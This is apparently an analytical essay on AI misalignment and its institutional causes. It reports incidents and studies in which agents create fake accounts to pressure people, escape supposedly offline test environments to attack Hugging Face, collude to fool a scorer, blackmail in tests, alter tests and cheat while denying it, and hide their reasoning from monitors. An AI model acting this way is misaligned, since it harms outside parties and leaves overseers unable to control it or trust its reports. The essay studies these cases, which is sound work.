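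AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Newer Claude models have behaved better in the same exercise, but the reason is unclear. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they could tell they were in a test.

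Some other incidents of 2026 look more like accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In each case Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that acts on a false statement from its operators is not obviously misaligned, unless it ignored good evidence that the statement was false.

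### Machines that have read about evil machines

In pre-training, language models learn to predict text that includes history and a great many stories about robots. If the AI systems in that text mostly lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off, a model may learn to expect this of AI systems and behave the same way when told it is one. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment. People would then have projected their own ruthlessness onto fictional machines, and the projection would have become true of real machines trained on those stories.

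They tested the idea by training language models from scratch on different text. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to replace about 9% of the text, removing most discussion of AI along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. The AI systems in one model's documents behaved badly, while those in the other's faced similar temptations and behaved well.

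The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two possible answers. The bad answer always offered something that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. These are the shares of bad answers before any post-training:

| What the model read | Dilemmas that the invented documents covered | Dilemmas that they did not cover |
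|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly makes a difference, since removing it cut the rate of misaligned answers by between a third and a half. The evidence that portrayals of evil AI in particular cause these answers is weaker. Adding more of those portrayals raised the rate by six points on dilemmas that matched the added documents and had no effect on the others. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so a score of 45% or 51% may reflect the lack of a settled preference more than a preference for misaligned answers. Because the blocklist removed nearly everything about AI, the experiment cannot separate the effect of novels from that of safety researchers'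 warnings, which are also in the training data.

Post-training unexpectedly reversed the order, and the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour now gave fewer bad answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though adding the bad documents nearer the end of pre-training did cause a lasting increase in bad answers. The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them gave 9% bad answers, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. All of these models were far smaller than the leading ones, and they were tested on choosing between two written answers, which is very different from acting.

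Kutasov and colleagues worked with much more capable models and came to a compatible view of the blackmail test. They think a gap in safety training explains the behaviour better than training that rewarded it by mistake or other parts of training that generalised badly. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. On this account, when the test put the model in charge of an email account, it treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like an AI character in one. They think it most likely learned how such characters behave from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it behaved badly under its own name too.

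Researchers trained the model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on fiction about AI systems that behave admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the fiction was not aimed at blackmail. In the best version of this training, the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the gains from the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning.

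Training on examples of good behavior worked better when the examples included reasoning. About 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in scenarios very similar to the tests lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehavior rate from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate dropped to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats in which Claude advised a person with an ethical dilemma worked at least as well, even though Claude faced no dilemma itself.

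These experiments give the story explanation considerable support, but they don't prove it. Good stories could improve a model even if bad ones had never harmed it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure what the stories need to contain.

### Cheating that no story taught

The agents that ran past the coin or hoarded useless keys had never read a word. No novelist could have given them the idea.

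Language models complicate this, because the text they were trained on influences everything they do. But in Betley's experiment, models with the same initial training behaved differently depending on which code examples they were later trained on. Stories in the initial training text may have supplied an idea of what a malicious assistant is like, but they cannot explain why one set of code examples evoked it and another did not. Tice and colleagues also tested whether training on good examples would protect a model against emergent misalignment, and found that it did not.

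Kutasov and colleagues say explicitly that their methods do not fix reward hacking. If a training program rewards code that passes certain tests, and a model discovers that it can get the reward by altering the tests, then training will strengthen the habit of altering tests, largely regardless of the model's views on robots.

Stories and rewards can also work together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed" and argues that nobody can assume it holds human principles by default. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a model that learns generally decent ways of thinking in pre-training. If developers then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend that thinking to permit whatever achieves them. Pachocki believes recent security incidents involving another company's model were probably an example. The invalid reasons AISI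 found in Mythos 5's reasoning fit this description fairly well. Pachocki works for a competitor, but he also reports that OpenAI's own agents exceeded their limits in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though they did not go as far as deceiving people.

Much of the human misconduct described in training data has nothing to do with machines. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible in theory partly because people constantly plot to deceive each other and then write about it. A developer could remove every story about evil robots and still leave in *The Prince*, spies' memoirs and records of several centuries of fraud trials. The agent in the AISI incident probably learned from human writing how a person might be pressured, and the exercise gave it a reason to try.

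### Evidence that the fear did not produce

The debunking claim requires that only people's experience of institutions supports the belief that AI is dangerous. By the end of 2026, several other pieces of evidence supported it too. How much weight each deserves depends on whether the fear itself could have produced it. By that standard the blackmail test is the weakest, because people who were already worried designed it, partly to get a reaction. The AISI incident is much stronger evidence. Feelings about capitalism don't explain why the agent invented people to harass a volunteer. The exercise measured hacking skill, and the institute's security staff first detected the problem when they noticed unusual traffic. AISI had little to gain from the embarrassment, and its own researchers had written a severe critique of alarming claims only a year before.

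The story explanation undermines the debunkers' argument. Suppose that writers who hated factories invented murderous robots, and that language models learned from those writers how an AI behaves. The fear would then have the origin that critics give it, and the machines would be dangerous because of it. Guy Kahane objects to off-track beliefs because people would hold them whatever the facts were, but here the belief helps make itself true. Similarly, a malicious rumour that a bank is about to fail can empty the bank, so even a depositor who knows that the rumour is malicious has reason to withdraw their money quickly. The sensible response is for developers to take more care over what they train their models on. The experiments suggest that adding good examples would do more than censoring bad ones.

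Nothing in these tests comes near a system seizing so much power that humanity permanently loses control. The agents in the AISI exercise overstepped to finish an assigned task, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. Ordinary caution by a few people stopped the worst attempts, although AISI adds that the margin was narrow in several cases. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic.

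Serious cases also seem to be rare. After the four incidents of unauthorised access, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no others as serious. The search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though two of the models often refused to help with it. But Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. Many people would approve of coaching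 whistleblowers, so behaviour can be called misaligned without being wicked.

A test that finds no sabotage is also hard to interpret. AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent", because establishing what a model will do when it gets the chance is harder than establishing what it can do. Pachocki expects models to get many more such chances. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His forecast is based partly on results inside OpenAI and goes well beyond what the incidents of 2026 establish.

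A permanent loss of control would probably require systems that keep a goal across tasks or work together towards one. In the AISI incident, one agent came closest to this when it left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents. Some of them later used what it had left behind, but all of the agents were still trying to solve the exercise.

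## How much of the danger comes from the institutions that build and use AI

Ted Chiang thought the fear of rogue machines was really a fear of capitalism. By the autumn of 2026, some critics of capitalism believed the warnings about such machines and blamed capitalism for the danger. The sociologist Nick Couldry argued this in November in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026).

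Couldry writes that the fears voiced inside AI companies "were not hype", and cites two from the September essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. One is that AI systems will soon take over the work of improving their own successors, and that people will lose control of where this leads. The other is that developers are losing the means to check the systems they already have. OpenAI used to rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Couldry thinks that alone would be a reason to stop in any reasonable world. Pachocki called self-improvement the only way to stay at the frontier, and asked only that developers pace it. Couldry treats this reasoning as a symptom of capitalism, which he calls a disease.

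The journalist Garrison Lovely had already joined the two concerns in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a Jacobin cover story from early 2024. He warned socialists that they were giving up their say over AI by refusing to think about what future systems could do. He also had a good answer to people who say we could always unplug a dangerous machine. He thought any model able to endanger everyone would probably also be worth more than anything else people own, so unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. In his example, the owners would prevent the shutdown without the machine doing anything, whereas Stuart Russell's coffee robot has its own reason to prevent it.

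Couldry uses "misalignment" in two senses. He applies it to models that hide their reasoning, which their developers did not intend. He also calls capitalism the deeper misalignment, meaning that developers intend the wrong things, such as profit and national economic advantage. A system that served those aims perfectly would be aligned in the first sense and might still be a disaster. His diagnosis explains quite well why OpenAI carries on while its checks are failing. It explains less well why the models hide their reasoning, since no shareholder wants a model that deceives its own developer. Couldry could reply that commercial pressure makes companies train models very hard on difficult tasks, and that models learn concealment from this training. That may well be true, but non-commercial institutions such as public hospitals would also want systems that are good at difficult tasks.

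In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) attribute AI systems' lack of context and factual mix-ups to the technology, but they think gaps in old political and economic systems have the most influence on how people develop and use AI. They propose taxing profits adequately, making companies pay for the energy they use and enforcing antitrust law, and they acknowledge that none of this is specific to AI. These may be good policies, but a tax seems unlikely to stop a model from tampering with its tests. Antitrust enforcement could even increase the pressure to rush if it left more companies racing each other.

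An institution can contribute to the danger by causing misalignment, by failing to catch it, or by doing harm with obedient AI. Showing each of these takes different evidence, and people who blame capitalism for the danger often switch between them without saying so.

### What six weeks buys

Some people who run AI companies accept part of Couldry's diagnosis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the risks of AI more acute. In a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the odds of people losing control of a model are not fixed, but depend on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. This is a moderate version of the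 root-cause claim, in which human choices determine how large the danger is but cannot reduce it to zero.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

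*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the delay. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its model implies that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic has delayed one training run but not the research behind it, so its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the pause.

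Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the same project's model. These figures are all very uncertain.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
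| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's case) | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

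Anthropic therefore gave up six weeks in a race where companies lead by months, and the world probably gained less than a week. This is strong evidence that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that slows down alone bears the whole loss but shares the small benefit with everyone.

The competition involves national rivalry as well as profit. Amodei thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason would still apply if the American public owned Anthropic. In *The silent bomb*, an essay for a socialist journal, Akrawi (2026) blames rivalry between major powers as well as between corporations. This explanation fits the companies' stated reasons better than blaming capitalism alone.

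Lifland wants governments to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping to do the research. This counts against the strongest form of the root-cause claim, because a short pause would be enough if haste were the only problem.

### Cheating at the same company

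If commercial pressure alone explained misaligned behaviour, a company's models should misbehave about equally often as long as the pressure on it stays the same. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a relevant test that gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. In one case described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a very large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

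| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer matters, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But cheating rates among Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, nearly as wide a range as across all developers. Google had the same shareholders and much the same rivals when it made each of them, so much of the difference must come from how it trained the models or from their abilities.

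That is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a company can greatly reduce cheating while still competing. But it is also consistent with the root-cause claim. Google may have put less effort into a cheaper model because it expected to earn less from it, in which case commercial pressure would also explain the variation within the company. More importantly, every developer in the table was competing with the others, so we can't tell from the table what any of them would have done without competition.

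None of the models in the table had a rate of zero, and a good result on one test may not carry over to another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks in July. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### How a market might restrain an agent

Couldry assumes that markets make misalignment worse. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has worked out a way in which they could make it better. In the model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and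 its own score. It therefore diverts capacity up to the point where

m × (profit from one more unit of useful work) = (score from one more unit of diversion).

Here m is the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster. With no such risk, m is 1.

Falling wages discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. Suppose that output is proportional to labour to the power 0.6 multiplied by useful AI work to the power 0.3, and that all agents divert half their capacity. Output then falls by about 19%. Firms want fewer workers, but the number of people looking for work has not changed, so wages also fall by 19% until everyone has a job again. Labour is now cheaper, and more of it is used with each remaining unit of useful AI than if wages had stayed the same. One more unit of useful AI therefore adds 62% more profit than before the diversion,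 compared with 19% more if wages had not fallen. An agent that cares about profit at all then has more reason to return to useful work.

In this account, nobody monitors the agents and firms don't need to be virtuous. But workers bear much of the cost of this discipline through lower wages, so the account would do little to reassure Couldry.

The discipline can also fail if, as Pinter assumes, diversion raises the chance of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the whole economy's output but does not affect the agents' scores. Suppose diverting half of all capacity creates an even chance of losing four-fifths of output. Firms then keep 60% of their income on average, so m is 0.6. The 62% gain disappears, because 1.62 × 0.6 is about 0.97. An agent that expects a disaster has less reason to do useful work, and by diverting more capacity it makes the disaster more likely. The same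 economy can therefore settle into a good state with little diversion or a bad one with a lot, and in either case the agents' expectations prove correct.

Each firm also ignores the risk that its own AI adds for everyone else. In Pinter's simplest economy, firms therefore buy too much AI capacity, and people would be better off if all firms cut back a little together. He finds that extra spending on checking the agents does not always help. When every firm checks more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement. A small coordinated shift of money from new capacity to checking can do better. But an economy with two sectors can behave differently, and in one of his examples people gain from more AI capacity.

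Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values to get a rough idea of the magnitudes. Their central estimates gave only one stable outcome, with fairly little diversion, "for now". Asking AI models is an odd way to measure how much they misbehave, and Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

Pinter assumes that agents value a proxy score and asks how the market responds. He does not derive misalignment from the profit motive. In his model, the agents' interest in profit restrains them, and an agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages. The market mishandles the shared risk, as it does with pollution. Couldry is therefore partly right about the root cause, but a regulator could correct much of this failure without abolishing the market.

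### Who catches the mistake

An institution that did not cause a fault may still be responsible for missing it. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that AI companies can police themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Amodei compared outside monitoring of his company to bank supervision. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties.

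According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. So the public first learned of the attack from the victim, which is roughly what Karpf would expect when no law requires the developer to disclose it.

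Better supervision would probably have limited the damage, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents tried to fool the scorer. Supervisors also need evidence of misbehavior, and if models get better at concealing their reasoning, as Pachocki fears, even an honest and well-paid inspector may find nothing wrong.

OpenAI has at least shown that a company can hold back a product under pressure. Couldry mentions that in late September it withdrew a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it was about to release. He wonders whether a company would do the same on the eve of a $2 trillion flotation. That is a fair question, but the withdrawal still counts against his claim that the conflict between profit and human life is inevitable.

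### Harm done with AI that obeys

Much of what critics fear from institutions could happen without misaligned AI. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) writes that the American military relied too much on AI to choose targets in Iran, and as a result bombed an elementary school and killed more than 100 children. The claim takes up one sentence of an opinion essay. To establish what part AI played, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, how old its information was, and what the officers who approved the strike had checked. If the software passed on an outdated record, the bombing was an accident that people failed to prevent, but if the officers knew about the school, it was much worse than an accident. Neither explanation involves a machine with its own goal, so the same thing could have happened with a perfectly aligned system.

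Grossman also refers to testimony from Israeli officers that AI target selection made them feel morally absolved when they killed civilians, because the machine seemed to have made the choice. People who can refuse are an institution's best safeguard. If officers approve every target the AI selects, the institution can lose that safeguard without removing any of them.

Profit can also weaken the safeguard. Grossman mentions an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI model with a very high error rate to deny claims. If that is true, the company would have had little reason to look for the errors, because each wrongful denial saved it money.

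Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which became public in early 2026, was about who may set limits on how an AI model is used. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Both sides wanted a model that reliably does as it is told. Alignment research cannot settle their disagreement, because it is about power, and many people would be uneasy about leaving the decision to either a company or a defence ministry.

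Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most extreme form of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers to occupy the capital and officials to keep the government running. Many coups have failed because some of these people refused. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove the need to persuade them.

Davidson and his co-authors worry most about three situations. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a company might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that later spread through the army and the civil service. Or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for their own use, and so out-plan everyone else. The paper recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look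 for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the strongest systems.

Fear of misaligned AI and fear of the people who build it can apply to the same system. An AI given a secret loyalty by an insider works as the insider intended, but to the company and its customers it is misaligned, because it pursues a goal they did not intend and conceals it. A method that detects hidden goals would help whether a flawed training process produced the goal or a conspirator put it there.

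### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody attempts a coup and no AI rebels.

People influence institutions on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government that depends on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and clerks has reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content. A company needs staff who are willing to work for it. If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions will replace people a few at a time, and each replacement may make sense on its own. Institutions that hold back will lose ground to their competitors. Eventually, governments might get most of their revenue from companies run by AI, and citizens would still have their votes but very little else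 to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that changes in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could lobby for rules that suit automated business, and the state would have less reason to resist. Voters might not object if AI systems also produced most of what they read and watched.

Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. Governments that live on oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and several do. But Norway already had a strong democracy and a capable civil service when it found oil, and it has spent much of the money on its people. So dependence on citizens is not the only thing that keeps a government decent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Norway still needs its citizens to run its schools, staff its army and pump the oil.

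This theory gives critics of institutions their strongest argument, because it does not require AI to go wrong in any technical sense. It also reverses the resemblance claim. Corporations and states have been less dangerous than a misaligned superintelligence largely because they need people to run them. In this account, they stop needing people, and the institutions themselves end up pursuing goals that nobody wants.

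### Four combinations

Whether an AI system is aligned is a separate question from whether the institution using it is sound. A sound institution here is one that answers to the people it affects and seriously tries to check its systems, though it can still make mistakes.

| | AI does what its developer and user intend | AI does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound institution** | A public hospital's system plans treatment well, and doctors review its work | In AISI's July 2026 exercise, agents from commercial developers attacked outsiders whom the institute had never meant to involve |
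| **Unsound institution** | A president who has lost an election stays in office with the help of an automated army | A company in a hurry sells an agent that games its safety tests, after dismissing the staff who would have noticed |

Critics such as Couldry mostly want to reform institutions (moving from the bottom row to the top), while alignment researchers want to align AI (moving from the right-hand column to the left). Neither is enough by itself, because cases like AISI's would remain even if every institution were reformed, and the president would still have his army if alignment were solved.

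Solving alignment before reforming institutions could make some dangers worse. People attempting a coup could rely on an automated army that followed orders exactly, whereas an erratic one might ruin the attempt. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described this trade-off. It is a good reason to reform institutions while researchers work on alignment, but a poor reason to neglect alignment, because an erratic army also endangers everyone else.

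If the hospital came to depend on its system so completely that no doctor could judge a treatment plan any more, it would move towards the bottom row, even if nobody had behaved badly and the system had never disobeyed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the same could gradually happen to whole societies.

### A public developer in no hurry

The clearest test of the root-cause claim would be a leading AI system built by a developer with no shareholders, rivals or deadline, but so far companies have built all the leading systems. The AISI exercise is only a partial test, because a public body ran it with models that commercial developers had trained. It shows that using a badly behaved agent for good public purposes does not make it behave well, but it cannot show how an agent trained by a public developer would have behaved.

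Soviet history gives some idea of what public ownership changes. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but its secret biological weapons programme let anthrax escape from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing at least 60 people. Before the Chernobyl disaster, the reactor's designers knew of a dangerous flaw that nobody had properly explained to the operators. Rivalry with the United States drove the weapons programme, and official secrecy made both disasters more likely. A public AI developer could be just as hurried and secretive if its government believed another country was ahead.

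A public developer might still be more careful than a company. A company gains directly when AI cuts its labour costs, and most of the damage from an accident may fall on other people. A government has to think about public order, employment and its own survival as well as growth, so it has more reason to pay for safety. The strongest incentive to automate everything quickly seems to come from the market. In response to such worries, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, calls for organised labour and state regulation to confront the danger together.

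An example with invented numbers shows how Couldry and the alignment researchers could both be right. Suppose a hurried developer produces a seriously misaligned system 40% of the time and misses the fault in half of those cases, so it releases a dangerous system 20% of the time. An unhurried developer produces such a system 20% of the time and misses the fault in a tenth of those cases, so it releases a dangerous one 2% of the time. Removing the hurry removes nine-tenths of the danger, so a critic of institutions can fairly say that institutions are responsible for most of it. But a reliable method of alignment would remove all of the danger, even at the hurried developer, so an alignment researcher can fairly attribute all of it to the technical problem. The shares add up to more than 100% because a disaster requires both a fault and a failure to catch it.

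In this example, the unhurried developer still produces a misaligned system one time in five. The true figure could be much lower, but there is little reason to expect zero. The researchers whose agents ran past the coin had no product to sell. A developer with plenty of time can refuse to release a system it does not understand. It can also look for coincidences like the coin's fixed position and vary the training to remove them, but it would have to find them with the same imperfect tests that everyone else has.

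## Whether talk of rogue AI draws attention away from institutions

Misaligned AI could be a real danger, and talk about it could still help powerful institutions escape scrutiny. Many critics argued in the autumn of 2026 that such talk was diverting attention from institutions. That September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months because he thought AI might wipe out humanity. Heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and fear of extinction became mainstream news. Bode (2026) responded in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that the press was covering the wrong disaster, and that the collapse of American regulators was much deadlier. Grossman accepted that extinction deserves some attention, but thought apocalyptic fantasies help anyone who opposes the proven ways of regulating a disruptive technology.

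O'Sullivan, who teaches English and digital humanities at University College Cork, gives the fullest version of this argument in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that while people debate whether a future machine might eliminate humanity, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device plans her route and monitors her bathroom breaks, or the moderators who view images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them. He adds that the executives who issue the warnings come to look like reluctant guardians, the only people able to protect everyone from what they are building.

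The argument requires four things to be true:

1. Attention to AI is limited.
2. Talk of rogue AI uses up attention that present harms would otherwise get.
3. Lawmakers therefore neglect those harms.
4. AI companies gain.

Talk of rogue AI could draw attention away from institutions even if no one is lying and the danger is real. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, thinks the language of superintelligence obscures what companies do, but he describes the people he meets at AI risk conferences as well-meaning experts. Some critics do think the danger is imaginary. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, calls AI with general, human-like intelligence an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

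### Whether worry runs out

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear reduces older ones. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, apply her idea to AI. They compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger, an endangered animal that people love, and climate change to the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered but which few people care about. The *Terminator* films make a hostile AI vivid without giving evidence that one is likely, so people may worry too much about it and too little about the climate. But Agar and Vilaça don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate they can't say how much worry would be too much.

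Weber later helped to test her idea during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (2023), which she wrote with Sisco, Constantino and others, found that as people paid more attention to the virus, they paid less to climate change but did not worry less about it. If the same is true of AI, voters may stay just as concerned about surveillance at work while hearing less about it.

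Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the diversion claim on AI directly. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. Three groups each read five headlines with a few lines of text. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets differed in subject but not in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was within ten years, or how much it would matter if it happened.

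The table compares people who read about extinction with people who read nothing. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | no figure | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | no figure | +0.12 |
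| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | no figure | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | no figure | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause it. It did not make them think AI less capable of immediate harm, and in the first study it made them think AI more capable of it. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where these readers thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because harms such as biased hiring seem smaller when compared with extinction. But that effect narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

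This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make readers less concerned about other harms, but much weaker evidence about politics. Participants could rate every harm at ten out of ten, so they never had to choose between them. A parliamentary committee has limited time, however, and a foundation that gives $10 million to alignment research cannot give the same $10 million to a trade union. Reading five headlines once also differs from seeing months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

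O'Sullivan's argument is probably strongest on funding. He describes how donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good per dollar, paid for research on AI safety and helped its supporters into government posts. Young researchers then went where the funding was. But to show diversion, he would need to know where the money would have gone otherwise. If a donor would have bought malaria nets, funding alignment research instead took no money away from helping warehouse workers.

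Displacement in news coverage is hard to measure because stories about AI's present harms can become more numerous while making up a smaller share of AI coverage. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 stories about AI a month, 60 of them about present harms. After a scare about rogue AI, it runs 300, of which 90 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 60% to 30%, but their number has risen by half. A critic could correctly cite the fall and a defender the rise, and they would still disagree about whether the newspaper had neglected anyone.

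### What governments did

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none discussed the chips, money, ownership and politics that any such AI would depend on. They argue that because public attention is limited, attention to one possible future takes attention away from another future or a present problem. They support this with examples from politics, some more convincing than others.

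In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decisions, also notes that Commission documents from as late as 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, so talk of extinction changed what officials discussed.

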